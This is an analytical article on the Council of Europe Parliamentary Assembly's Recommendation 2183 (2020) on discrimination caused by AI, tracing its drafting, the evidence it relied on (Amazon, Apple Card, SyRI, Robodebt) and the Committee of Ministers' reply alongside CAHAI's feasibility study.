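# Recommendation 2183 (2020) of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly on discrimination caused by AI, and the Committee of Ministers' reply

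## What is Recommendation 2183, and how did it come about?

Recommendation 2183 (2020), *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, is a three-paragraph text that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) adopted on 22 October 2020. In it, the Assembly asked the organisation's governments to take account of the serious effect that artificial intelligence (AI) could have on equality and non-discrimination when they assessed whether an international legal framework for AI was necessary and feasible. The first two paragraphs are where the Assembly refers to a longer resolution of the same day and recalls that member states must already respect both rights under the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter, and the third contains the request.

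Recommendation 2183 created no new rights or obligations. Its potential effect depended on who made the request, who received it, and what response the governments owed the Assembly.

### The institutions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It is not part of the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it. By its own count, it had 47 member states in 2020; it now has 46. All of them have acceded to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights monitors how they observe it.

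The Statute of the Council of Europe (1949) gives the organisation two organs. The Committee of Ministers acts on the organisation's behalf. Each member state has one seat and one vote there, and the seat belongs to its foreign minister, though the Ministers' Deputies do the day-to-day work. The Assembly is the "deliberative organ". National parliaments choose its members from their own ranks, and delegations range from two members for Andorra to 18 for France. Nobody may sit in both organs.

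The Assembly can debate nearly anything within the organisation's aims, but it cannot make treaties. It once asked for a formal role in adopting them. The Committee of Ministers declined in *Parliamentary scrutiny of international institutions* (2003), but offered to keep consulting the Assembly on drafts. Governments would therefore have to draw up any European treaty on AI, and members of the Assembly could press them to do it well.

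Governments had already started to consider a legal framework for AI. The foreign ministers agreed in Helsinki on 17 May 2019 that AI was developing fast enough for the organisation to explore one, according to the announcement in the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019). Their Deputies then set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). Its mandate was approved on 11 September 2019 and it first met on 18–20 November, according to a Council of Europe information note (2019).

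The mandate, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), ran until 31 December 2021. CAHAI had to examine whether a legal framework for the development, design and application of AI was feasible and what it might contain. It had to start from the organisation's existing standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Each state had one vote, cast by its government experts. The Assembly could send representatives without a vote, as could the EU, observer states such as the United States and Japan, internet companies and civil society groups. The plan was for two three-day plenary meetings a year.

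This mandate did address equality. The Deputies told CAHAI to take "due account of a gender perspective", of building cohesive societies and of the rights of people with disabilities, and to appoint a Gender Equality Rapporteur from its members. But the mandate does not use the word "discrimination" or mention race, ethnic origin, age or religion. Human rights standards arguably cover all of these by implication, since they include non-discrimination. The Assembly's request still went further, because it named equality and non-discrimination explicitly and did not limit them to particular groups.

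### Resolutions and recommendations

Like all Assembly recommendations, Recommendation 2183 is a proposal to the Committee of Ministers about something that governments can do and the Assembly cannot. It carries less weight than a recommendation from the Committee of Ministers, which gives guidance to all the member governments. That guidance is not binding, but the Committee can ask governments what they have done about it.

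In a resolution, by contrast, the Assembly decides a matter within its own powers or expresses a view for which it alone is responsible. These definitions appear in the 2026 draft rules, PACE's *Restructuring and streamlining of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure*. Efstathiou (2026), in *Restructuring and streamlining of the Rules of Procedure*, described the redraft as making no significant material changes. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies, draws the same distinction and adds that resolutions most often include proposals to national legislatures and international institutions.

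| Text | Who adopts it | Whom it addresses | Majority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly resolution | The Assembly | States, parliaments and others | Simple majority | Resolution 2343 (2020), on AI and discrimination |
| Assembly recommendation | The Assembly | The Committee of Ministers | Two-thirds | Recommendation 2183 (2020) |
| Committee of Ministers recommendation | The Committee of Ministers | Member governments | Unanimity on paper, two-thirds by agreement | CM/Rec(2020)1, on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems |

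The last majority in the table is for the Committee's recommendations to governments. The Council of Europe's Statute requires a unanimous vote for these, but in November 1994 the ministers made what they called a "Gentleman's Agreement" that no delegation would insist on unanimity once two-thirds were in favour.

Recommendation 2183 is brief because the Assembly put nearly everything it wanted into the resolution, where it could address states, national parliaments and companies directly. The recommendation contains only the point that needed the Committee of Ministers.

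### The duty to reply

Under Article 22 of the Statute, the Assembly presents its conclusions to the Committee of Ministers "in the form of recommendations". Article 15 requires the Committee, on such a recommendation or on its own initiative, to "consider the action required" to further the organisation's aim. The Statute's chapter on the Committee sets no deadline, does not require the Committee to agree, and does not expressly require a written answer to each recommendation.

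The Committee set these deadlines itself. In 1998 it adopted a target of nine months. In its 2003 reply the Committee of Ministers admitted that it had not always met this target, and undertook to answer in under six months, or nine at most in exceptional cases. In July 2012 the Committee of Ministers (2012) informed the Assembly that guidelines from that February had reduced the target to three months "whenever possible". All these promises were qualified, and the reply to Recommendation 2183 took eleven months.

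The voting rule for replies also comes from an agreement among the ministers. The Statute does not set one, according to a footnote in its published version. Since November 1994, the Committee has adopted replies by two-thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all the representatives entitled to sit. It first makes "every effort" to reach consensus within a reasonable time. A single government therefore cannot veto a reply, but the search for consensus can delay one for a long time.

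A memorandum that the Committee of Ministers (2009) passed on to the Assembly illustrates the usual procedure. The Deputies communicate a recommendation to their governments and usually also send it to the organisation's expert committees, with a deadline for comments. One of the Deputies' rapporteur groups, which divide the work by subject, then drafts a reply for the Deputies to adopt. In the cases listed in the memorandum, the expert committees had between about six weeks and nearly five months to comment, so a three-month target leaves little time to spare.

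The memorandum, which the Deputies examined in November 2008, lists 23 recommendations still waiting for a final reply. Several attempts to reach consensus on one, about the future status of Kosovo, had failed. Another concerned people missing from the conflicts in the South Caucasus. The Deputies had postponed work on a draft after the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, more than a year after the Assembly's vote. AI and discrimination was not a bitter political dispute like these, but the Deputies would also handle a recommendation on it.

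### From motion to vote

Recommendation 2183 began with a motion that 24 Assembly members from 13 countries tabled on 22 January 2019, before CAHAI existed. The rules require at least 20 signatures from five national delegations. The first signatory was Damien Thiéry, a Belgian liberal. Thirteen of the 24 belonged to the liberal group, nine to the socialists and two to the centre-right European People's Party.

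In *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2019), Thiéry, Bayr and colleagues argued that algorithms often skew the information people receive online and so reinforce prejudice. Algorithms were also increasingly the basis for decisions such as which candidates to select or how to allocate public resources. They wrote that machine learning tends to reproduce discriminatory outcomes because it works from existing data. They wanted the Assembly to identify the main risks, collect good practices and draw up concrete proposals for member states.

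The original motion was for a resolution. It contained no request to the Committee of Ministers and no mention of a treaty, which is unsurprising because the Helsinki meeting was still four months away. The recommendation was added later, most likely because the governments had by then begun an assessment that the Assembly could try to influence.

The Assembly's Bureau, which consists of its President, vice-presidents and the chairs of its political groups and committees, decides where motions go. The motion's formal reference to the Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination is dated 12 April 2019. The liberal group's newsletter, *ALDE PACE newsletter n 2 2019* (ALDE-PACE, 2019), lists the motion among four by the group's members that went to committees for report. Another of the four, on connections between human beings and machines, went to the legal affairs committee.

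Christophe Lacroix, a Belgian socialist who had signed Thiéry's motion, was the rapporteur, the member who prepares a report and its draft texts for a committee. In *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, Lacroix (2020) said he wanted to propose "a basic international framework for human-oriented AI". Its foundations would be ethics, solidarity, equality, non-discrimination and human rights.

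He set out the same aim at an equality committee hearing in Paris. According to PACE's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, Alice Coucke, a machine learning scientist at the Paris company Snips, traced bias to datasets in which some groups hardly appear, to the prejudices of the people who label the data, and to historical records shaped by years of inequality. Aydan Iyigüngör of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights said auditors can detect discrimination by creating profiles to use as testers, or by working out which data contributed most to an algorithm's result. The participants agreed that auditing depends on transparency and on being able to explain and trace a system's results. They also wanted safeguards based on international cooperation. The report covers the hearing's main themes, with chapters on biased data, the lack of diversity among developers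 and the opacity of algorithms.

Lacroix was not working alone on AI. Lacroix lists six other Assembly reports in preparation at the same time:

- AI in policing and criminal justice
- brain-computer interfaces
- the legal aspects of autonomous vehicles
- the democratic governance of AI
- AI and labour markets
- AI in health care

The Committee on Social Affairs, Health and Sustainable Development had tabled the motion on jobs, PACE's *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2018), six weeks before Thiéry's motion. The Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy followed with PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2019) on 10 April 2019, two days before Thiéry's motion reached the equality committee. Lacroix wrote that questions of equality came up in all these fields, but "for the sake of efficiency" he touched on them only briefly and kept to other aspects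 of discrimination. This division of work helps to explain why Lacroix, who wanted a basic international framework for AI, ended with a recommendation about discrimination alone.

The equality committee adopted his draft resolution and draft recommendation unanimously, according to PACE's news item *Artificial intelligence*. The report appeared on 29 September 2020 as document 15151. By then the pandemic had led the Assembly to cancel its spring session, and in the summer its Standing Committee had debated and voted on reports instead, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly adopts a new working method*. On 15 September the Assembly's President, Rik Daems, who had signed Thiéry's motion, announced that the Standing Committee would do the same in the autumn.

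The Standing Committee can act for the whole Assembly. *PACE's October session replaced by Standing Committee meeting* (Leblanc, 2020) lists its members as the President, 20 vice-presidents, and the chairs of five political groups, 47 national delegations and nine committees, which makes about eighty seats. For the meeting planned for 12 and 13 October, all Assembly members could follow the debates and speak by video link, but only Standing Committee members could vote.

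It adopted both of Lacroix's texts unanimously on 22 October, according to a second PACE news item also titled *Artificial intelligence*. The only change of substance from the draft recommendation was an added reference to the revised European Social Charter alongside the original one. The request to the ministers stayed as Lacroix's committee had worded it.

The unanimous vote among the leaders of delegations and political groups is good evidence that the request met no organised opposition, but weaker evidence of enthusiasm. A parliamentarian risks very little by asking governments to take something into account, and the vote does not show how many would have supported a firmer demand.

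The Assembly's vote also came only eight weeks before CAHAI adopted its feasibility study on 17 December. The Committee of Ministers had approved CAHAI's first progress report on 23 September, according to the Council of Europe's web page *CAHAI*. CAHAI's policy development group had held its second meeting on 15 and 16 October, the week before the vote.

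## What exactly did the Assembly ask for, and on what evidence?

In Recommendation 2183, the Assembly made a very small request and based it on a long report. Later inquiries have confirmed the harm in one of the report's best-known cases and cast doubt on another.

### The three paragraphs

In the opening paragraph, the Assembly notes that it adopted Resolution 2343 while CAHAI was still at work, so its request came partway through the governments' assessment.

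In the second paragraph, which recalls existing duties, the Assembly cites the Convention as the European Court of Human Rights interprets it, and both versions of the Social Charter as the European Committee of Social Rights interprets them. Through interpretation, judges can apply an old treaty to a new technology without waiting for governments to amend it, so on the Assembly's own account a state that discriminated by algorithm was already breaking the law. The recommendation does not explain what a new legal framework would add to that existing law.

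The recommendation ends by asking the ministers to "take into account" AI's "particularly serious potential impact" on equality and non-discrimination when assessing a legal framework. This left the outcome to the ministers, who could have weighed the effect on equality, decided that no treaty was needed, and still complied. The Assembly did not request a treaty or an equality article in one, set a deadline, or ask the ministers to show how they had weighed the matter.

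The word "potential" is cautious. Lacroix wrote in a chapter heading of his report that AI "already produces discriminatory results", and the Assembly also treated the harm as a present fact in Resolution 2343.

### A treaty request on the same day

The Assembly was much more direct in Recommendation 2181, on the democratic governance of AI, which it also adopted on 22 October 2020. That recommendation was based on a report by Deborah Bergamini for the political affairs committee.

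| | Recommendation 2183 | Recommendation 2181 |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the ministers | Take account of AI's impact on equality | Support the preparation of a legally binding instrument |
| Position on a treaty | None | In favour, "possibly in the form of a convention" |
| Content requested | None | Coverage of AI's whole life cycle and of all stakeholders, with mechanisms for implementation |
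| Mention of discrimination | Yes | None |
| Deadline | None | None, though the Assembly wanted "strong and swift action" |

The last two columns suggest a more charitable explanation for Lacroix's modest wording. His committee had little need to ask for a treaty when another committee was already asking for one, and his text could address equality, which Bergamini's never mentions, referring only to human rights in general. But this division drew some attention away from Lacroix's subject. Leblanc, in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*, led with the treaty and counted five AI reports, on work, health, criminal justice, autonomous vehicles and democratic governance, leaving out the one on discrimination.

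Resolution 2343 contains most of the concrete demands on discrimination. It called on member states to close gaps in their anti-discrimination laws, spare victims a disproportionate burden of proof, strengthen equality bodies (independent national institutions that promote equality and help victims), and bring more women and minorities into technical education. It called on national parliaments to debate public authorities' use of AI, make governments notify them before deploying it, and require a public register of such uses. It invited, rather than called on, companies and public bodies to build equality into their systems from the outset and to test them before use.

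### How Lacroix explained the problem

In his report for PACE, Lacroix defined his subject by its effects. He argued that rules should cover automated decision-making in general, especially where it relies on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. This broad scope is sensible in a report on discrimination, because the technique matters little to a person who loses a benefit. It also means that some of his evidence concerns quite simple software.

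His explanation starts with data. If employers in some field hired few women, or lenders refused credit to certain groups, software that reproduces historical patterns will continue the discrimination. Some people are also missing from the data. Medical researchers long excluded women from trials, for example, so they know less about how women respond to medicines. Proxies, which are measurable substitutes for something harder to measure, cause two problems. Many states refuse to collect ethnic data and use country of birth instead, which misses people who may still face discrimination though their families have lived in the country for generations. An algorithm can also infer ethnicity from a postcode or search history, even when nobody has recorded it.

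Better data alone would not prevent discrimination, because it can also result from the choice of what a system optimises. Lacroix gives the example of Facebook's advertising tool, which let advertisers maximise views, engagement or sales. If showing homes for sale to a higher proportion of white users produced more engagement, the algorithm would do so at the expense of black users. Policing can produce a feedback loop when officers search poor neighbourhoods, record more crime there, and feed the records into software that directs them back to the same streets.

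In this account, opacity can stop victims from proving that a decision was discriminatory, though it does not make the decision discriminatory. Companies treat their algorithms as valuable intellectual property, and Lacroix wrote that even designers often cannot explain a particular result.

Lacroix also wrote that a lack of diversity in technology companies "translates directly into discriminatory AI". This is the weakest part of his argument. He cited evidence that women leave technology companies mid-career twice as often as men, which shows a problem inside the companies but not in their products. The researcher Safiya Umoja Noble's work on how search engines reproduce racist prejudice comes closer to supporting his claim, but neither piece of evidence establishes that a more diverse team would build a fairer system.

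### Cases about discrimination

Amazon's recruiting tool is a clear example of software that learned to discriminate. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article, describes the project based on accounts from five people familiar with it. Amazon trained its models on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed". Amazon neutralised the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that the models would not sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

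Lacroix wrote that Amazon abandoned its recruiting tool in 2018 because of gender bias. Dastin reported that the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, and the story came out in 2018. The tool also often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random, so bias was not the only reason. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence for the mechanism Lacroix described, but it does not show that any particular woman lost a job.

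In 2020 the Apple Card case looked at least as strong. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur had complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Lacroix reported that men received limits many times higher than women "in an identical situation", and opened two chapters with quotations from Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who had complained about the card.

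The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) five months after the Assembly's vote. The department regulates Goldman Sachs Bank USA, which decided who got the card and on what terms. The department's analysts ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing applicants with similar finances, on data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of a neutral policy with unlawfully unequal effects. Partners who shared their finances typically had different credit scores from each other, sometimes because the mortgage was in only one name.

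The bank could also explain its decision on every person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debt and missed payments. That undercuts Lacroix's use of the Apple Card as an example of an algorithm that its own designers could not explain. But the customers were right that they could not get an explanation. US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for setting a low limit, and new cardholders had to wait six months to appeal.

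The case is now evidence of poor transparency rather than unlawful sex discrimination. It still gives some support to Lacroix's argument about data. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that lawful factors such as income and credit history can carry the effects of past discrimination into present decisions. The Department found similar outcomes for people with equivalent characteristics, but those characteristics themselves reflect past inequality.

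Online advertising provides better evidence of discrimination than the Apple Card does. Lacroix reports that the US housing department charged Facebook in March 2019 with enabling discrimination, because advertisers could choose not to show housing to users with interests such as "hijab fashion". The charge did not establish that Facebook had broken the law, but the company agreed to change its algorithms. Lacroix also cites research on job advertisements that advertisers had not deliberately targeted by sex or ethnicity. Those for janitors and taxi drivers still reached a higher proportion of minorities, and those for secretaries and preschool teachers a higher proportion of women.

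### Cases about error and due process

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits and taxes. It combined up to 17 categories of data from different authorities and gave people points for each risk indicator that applied to them. A score above a fixed threshold could lead to a report that the person was worth investigating.

Lacroix cites a check on water use that officials ran to find people who claimed benefits as single householders while living with someone. They matched the records of 63,000 recipients and detected 42 cases of fraud, or 0.07%. He presents the check as a SyRI pilot, but it seems to have come earlier. *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State*, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's account of the 2019 court hearing, says a water check of this kind pre-dated SyRI. At that hearing, the state's lawyer argued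 for keeping the indicators secret because claimants who knew them might leave their taps running.

The percentage means that officials searched the records of 1,500 people for each fraud they found, which is a serious intrusion for a small return. It does not show how often they accused the wrong person, because it is calculated from everyone they checked, not only those they flagged.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) is the best account of SyRI's legal flaws. The judges ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention, mainly because nobody outside the government could see or verify how the system worked. They did not find that SyRI discriminated. The state confirmed using SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk of links based on bias, for instance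 against people of low socio-economic status or with an immigrant background. They could not tell whether the safeguards removed this risk, because the state had kept the risk model secret. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* later came closer to direct evidence, describing similar profiling in dozens of low-income Dutch neighbourhoods. The risk indicators included having a partner abroad and, for single mothers, having given birth while receiving benefits. The second indicator singles out women by definition. But this evidence concerns programmes that resembled SyRI, so it does not establish what SyRI's own secret model contained.

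Australia's Robodebt scheme was cruder. The government compared benefit records with tax data and used "income averaging", which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits and to owe money back. Lacroix accurately described both this flaw and the reversed burden of proof, which required people to disprove the discrepancy through an online form or lose benefits.

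The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later supported his account, concluding that averaging, as the government used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted its verdict of "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its finding was of error and illegality rather than discrimination. Averaging gives wrong results for anyone with irregular earnings, and although such people are often poor, the commission's central finding did not depend on their belonging to a protected group. Robodebt was also not technically an AI system, as the lawyer Raymond Sun pointed out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, and it belongs in Lacroix's report only because his definition is wide.

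This evidence easily supports the phrase "potential impact". "Particularly serious" depends less on any single case than on how many people are affected and how hard the decisions are to challenge. One flawed rule can affect tens of thousands of people, and Lacroix argued that those least able to contest it suffer most. SyRI and Robodebt support his argument, but they would equally support a recommendation about due process rather than discrimination.

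### Why international rules?

Lacroix argued that national measures were essential but insufficient, because "the technology and algorithms used know no borders". He admitted that his private-sector examples were mostly American, but said the same companies' algorithms could discriminate in every Council of Europe state. Major companies had drawn up ethical charters, but these were not binding. He therefore wanted common legal standards, with procedures for auditing systems against human rights law. The Assembly was more hesitant in Resolution 2343, saying that international standards "also appear to be needed".

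The ruling by The Hague District Court is the best argument against Lacroix. The judges stopped SyRI without an AI treaty by applying the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, which the Assembly cites in Recommendation 2183. New York's regulator likewise investigated the Apple Card under lending laws that go back to the 1970s. The point about borders does not apply to SyRI and Robodebt, because governments ran both systems for their own populations. Lacroix also conceded that companies and authorities "do find ways to resolve the problem" once they face evidence of discrimination.

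He answered that they should do so sooner, and the dates support him. The SyRI legislation was in force for six years before the court ruled on it. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Existing law also left unresolved whether SyRI discriminated, because the judges could not examine the model. A duty to test systems for bias before use and to disclose how they work would address that gap.

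It is harder to show that such a duty must be international, because a national parliament could enact one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked Australia's government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias. Nearly three years later, the Australian MP Kate Chaney complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that nothing had changed.

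Governments can be slow to restrict their own systems, and the SyRI ruling also supports Lacroix's argument on this point. The judges could set aside a Dutch law because an international treaty ranked above it. Binding international rules were useful in that case, but they already existed. A new treaty would add most if it contained specific duties to test and disclose, and the Assembly did not ask the ministers for any in Recommendation 2183.

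## How did the Committee of Ministers reply?

The Committee of Ministers replied on 22 September 2021, eleven months after the Assembly's vote, and PACE published the text three days later as document 15378. The Deputies adopted the four-paragraph reply on the ministers' behalf. The ministers shared the Assembly's concern, described decisions they had taken in May, and made one new commitment, which was to "bear in mind" the request in future work. They did not say whether equality had affected their view of a legal framework, although that was the point of the request.

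### Comments from the expert committees

The ministers first sent the recommendation for "possible comments" to three intergovernmental committees: the Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI), the Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH), and CAHAI, which was carrying out the assessment.

In the Council of Europe's *Observations of the Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion* (2021), dated 8 January, CDADI welcomed the recommendation and wanted governments to deal with the problem in a "timely and comprehensive manner". It drew on a study by the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius for the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI), the Council of Europe's monitoring body on racism. CDADI emphasised equality bodies most, because they can investigate cases, advise victims, go to court and warn organisations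 that use AI about the risks. It also repeated ECRI's view that the same technologies could help combat racism.

CDADI undertook to "continue to emphasise" the effect on equality in CAHAI's assessment of whether a legal framework was necessary and feasible. CAHAI had adopted its feasibility study three weeks earlier, so CDADI could no longer influence the study, but it could still influence CAHAI's work on the content of a framework, which had a year left to run. CDADI also said it would consider doing its own work on AI.

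By June this had become a plan, and the Council of Europe's *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2183(2020)* (2021) noted that CDADI's workplan for 2022–2023 included "a sectoral instrument on AI, non-discrimination and equality". This is the most concrete item in either set of comments, although CDDH did not say that the recommendation had prompted it.

CDDH proposed little of its own. It reaffirmed that states must respect both rights and supported the other committees' work. It thought a handbook on human rights and AI would be "highly appropriate", but reported a proposal to postpone it to 2022–2025 to avoid duplicating others' work. It also attributed the Assembly's request to Resolution 2343, although the request is in Recommendation 2183, which CDDH reproduced in full below its comments.

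The ministers did not say in their reply whether CAHAI had commented, and the word "possible" meant CAHAI did not have to. CAHAI's feasibility study is the best evidence of how it treated the subject.

### Four paragraphs and one promise

The first paragraph of the reply covers only this consultation. In the second, the ministers shared the Assembly's concerns about "potential risks" and reaffirmed that states must respect equality and non-discrimination under the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter. The Assembly had made the same point more fully, with references to the revised Charter and to how the treaties are interpreted. CDDH had kept these references, but the ministers left them out. This was probably loose drafting rather than policy, because a month later they cited the case law of the European Court of Human Rights in a reply about AI in policing.

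The ministers then added that AI can help combat discrimination by detecting and mitigating human bias. CAHAI had used nearly the same words in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), where it suggested using AI to detect biased decisions, monitor how often women appear in the media, and analyse discriminatory structures in organisations. These uses are plausible, but CAHAI gave no evidence there that any of them had reduced discrimination. Version 0.3 of the Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020), from October, was more sceptical and said that removing all bias in AI systems, or even with them, was likely to remain "wishful thinking".

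The third paragraph is the longest, and nearly all of it is a report of what the ministers had decided in Hamburg on 21 May 2021. They had taken note of the feasibility study and given priority to work on a legal framework. They had also invited their Deputies to focus on a framework that could combine two elements:

- a binding "transversal" instrument, meaning a treaty with general principles for AI in all fields
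- further instruments, binding or not, for particular sectors

In Hamburg, the ministers set a direction and a target date of May 2022 for starting negotiations on the transversal instrument, but they did not finally commit governments to a treaty. They called the framework "possible" and said it "can" include a binding instrument, and the Deputies still had to examine "the full range of possible options".

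The Hamburg decision also did not specifically concern equality. The ministers quoted its passage on AI at length in their reply to Recommendation 2181, which PACE published in July. That passage covers human rights, democracy, the rule of law, innovation and consultation, but not discrimination. In the reply to Recommendation 2183, the only link between the decision and equality is the ministers' observation that the feasibility study contained "numerous references" to AI's impact on equality.

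In the last paragraph, the ministers promised to bear the request in mind "in future work in this field". This promise is broader than the Assembly's request, since it covers the drafting of a treaty and of any sectoral instruments. It is also weaker, because it is not tied to a decision that the Assembly could use to check whether it was kept. The ministers also avoided saying whether they had considered the recommendation in Hamburg, seven months after receiving it.

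### The replies to Recommendations 2181 and 2182

Around the same time, the ministers also answered two other AI recommendations that the Assembly had adopted on the same day as Recommendation 2183. Recommendation 2181 was Bergamini's request for a treaty. Recommendation 2182 concerned policing and criminal justice, and the reply to it is the Council of Europe's *Justice by algorithm* (2021).

| | 2181, democratic governance | 2183, discrimination | 2182, policing and justice |
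|---|---|---|---|
| Date of reply | 7 July 2021 | 22 September 2021 | 20 October 2021 |
| Time since the vote | Eight and a half months | Eleven months | Almost twelve months |
| Hamburg decision | Quoted at length | Summarised | Summarised, largely in the same words |
| Discrimination | Not mentioned | Main subject | One of three specific concerns |
| Closing promise | To keep the Assembly informed | To bear the request in mind | None |

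The three replies all came well after the three-month target. All of them contain the invitation to the Deputies to focus on a transversal instrument, and the replies to Recommendations 2182 and 2183 use the same sentence about starting negotiations by May 2022. Only the reply on discrimination contains the shared concern about equality, the point about human bias, the "numerous references" and the promise to bear the request in mind. The most definite part of that reply is text that the ministers also used elsewhere.

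The ministers were more forthright about discrimination in their reply on policing. They agreed with the Assembly that AI, if not properly regulated, risked a "particularly serious impact on human rights", and put non-discrimination first among the rights at stake. In their reply on discrimination, they used "particularly serious" only when repeating the Assembly's request. In the policing reply, they also gave a reason for international rules that Lacroix could have used. They wanted to avoid "regulatory patchworks", in which standards vary from country to country.

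Bergamini's recommendation received the most useful answer, because the ministers could cite both a decision to focus on a binding instrument and a start date for negotiations. Lacroix's request was easier to grant, which also made it easier to answer without taking any action.

### Equality in the feasibility study

The ministers' claim about "numerous references" is accurate, though it rather understates how much the study covers discrimination. CAHAI's study listed discrimination first among its concerns about AI, and returned to it when discussing face recognition, recruitment, gaps in the law and remedies for victims. Like Lacroix, CAHAI traced discrimination to a system's data and design, the environment it operates in and the way people use it.

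CAHAI argued that discrimination is also easy to miss when systems are opaque and nobody has to report on them or open them to audit. It cited the low number of complaints to equality bodies and of court cases as evidence. This evidence is weak, because complaints and cases would also be rare if there were little discrimination. The SyRI judgment illustrates the problem better.

The study also explains what a new framework would add to existing law, a question the Assembly's recommendation left open. CAHAI accepted that non-discrimination law already applies to AI and gives some protection, but it pointed to gaps, citing an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius's study for ECRI. In the example, an online shop's system finds that people who use a certain web browser are willing to pay more, and the shop charges them higher prices. This may be unfair, but non-discrimination law does not cover it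 because choice of browser is not a protected characteristic like sex or ethnicity.

Lawyers distinguish direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Discrimination through proxies such as postcodes does not fit easily into either category. CAHAI thought that machine learning might make the distinction inadequate.

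The Council of Europe study proposed turning the general right into specific duties for states. They should examine AI most strictly in sensitive fields such as policing, asylum, health, social security and employment. When they buy AI systems, they should make equality a requirement and have the systems independently audited for discriminatory effects before use. They should also set requirements for data quality, algorithm design and testing that apply to both public and private users.

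These duties are far more specific than anything in Recommendation 2183. However, CAHAI presented them as ones that "could be potentially considered for inclusion" in a legal instrument, and the ministers only took note of the study. They told the Assembly that their experts had often mentioned discrimination, but not that the experts had proposed audits for it.

### What changed after the vote

The number of references does not show that the Assembly influenced them, since CAHAI could have written them anyway. Comparing two drafts, one from nine days before the vote and one from twenty days after it, helps to assess whether it did.

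The earlier draft, of 13 October, already listed discrimination first among its concerns. A short section on equality warned that AI could perpetuate and amplify bias and that opacity could hide it. Elsewhere, the draft described how systems for detecting credit card fraud may discriminate against poorer people whose spending looks "unusual", and how biased software for assessing workers could undermine equal opportunities. CAHAI was therefore taking equality into account before the Assembly asked the ministers to do so.

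The section on equality was much better by 11 November, in version 0.5 of the Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020). It now explained where bias comes from, gave more attention to women, and discussed the lack of diversity among AI developers. Lacroix's report, which the draft cited in a footnote, had covered all of this and may have prompted the changes.

However, the recommendation may not have prompted these changes. The drafters rewrote the sections on privacy and freedom of expression just as thoroughly. The October text was very rough, and an editorial note in it suggested dropping the whole part on risks to particular rights. CAHAI's policy development group also met between that draft and the Assembly's vote, so its members may have requested the changes before the recommendation existed. The drafters took their figures on diversity from the research institute AI Now,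 not from Lacroix.

The effect of the Assembly's vote shows most clearly in CAHAI's summary of the Assembly's work. In October the drafters mentioned only one of the reports due for adoption on the 22nd, Bergamini's. In November they listed all seven, including Lacroix's report on discrimination. The final study kept the list but singled out Bergamini's report as "of significant relevance".

CAHAI made further changes before it adopted the study on 17 December:

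| Subject | Draft of 11 November | Final study of 17 December |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment on grounds the law does not protect | The right "should extend to all unjust differentiation grounds" | AI can cause such treatment, but the right is not extended to it |
| Requirements to counter discrimination | No limit stated | "Proportionate to the risks involved" |
| Checks for discrimination | Independent audit before use | The same, plus periodic audits and reviews |
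| Groups at particular risk | Women, and vulnerable groups in general | Also names racial, ethnic and cultural origin |
| Burden of proof, in the section on remedies | Not mentioned | States should apply the rules on sharing or reversing it |

The first change is the most important loss, because under the November wording the shop's customers could have claimed that they were treated unfairly because of their browser. In the final study, CAHAI only acknowledged the problem and moved some experts' idea of a catch-all clause to a footnote.

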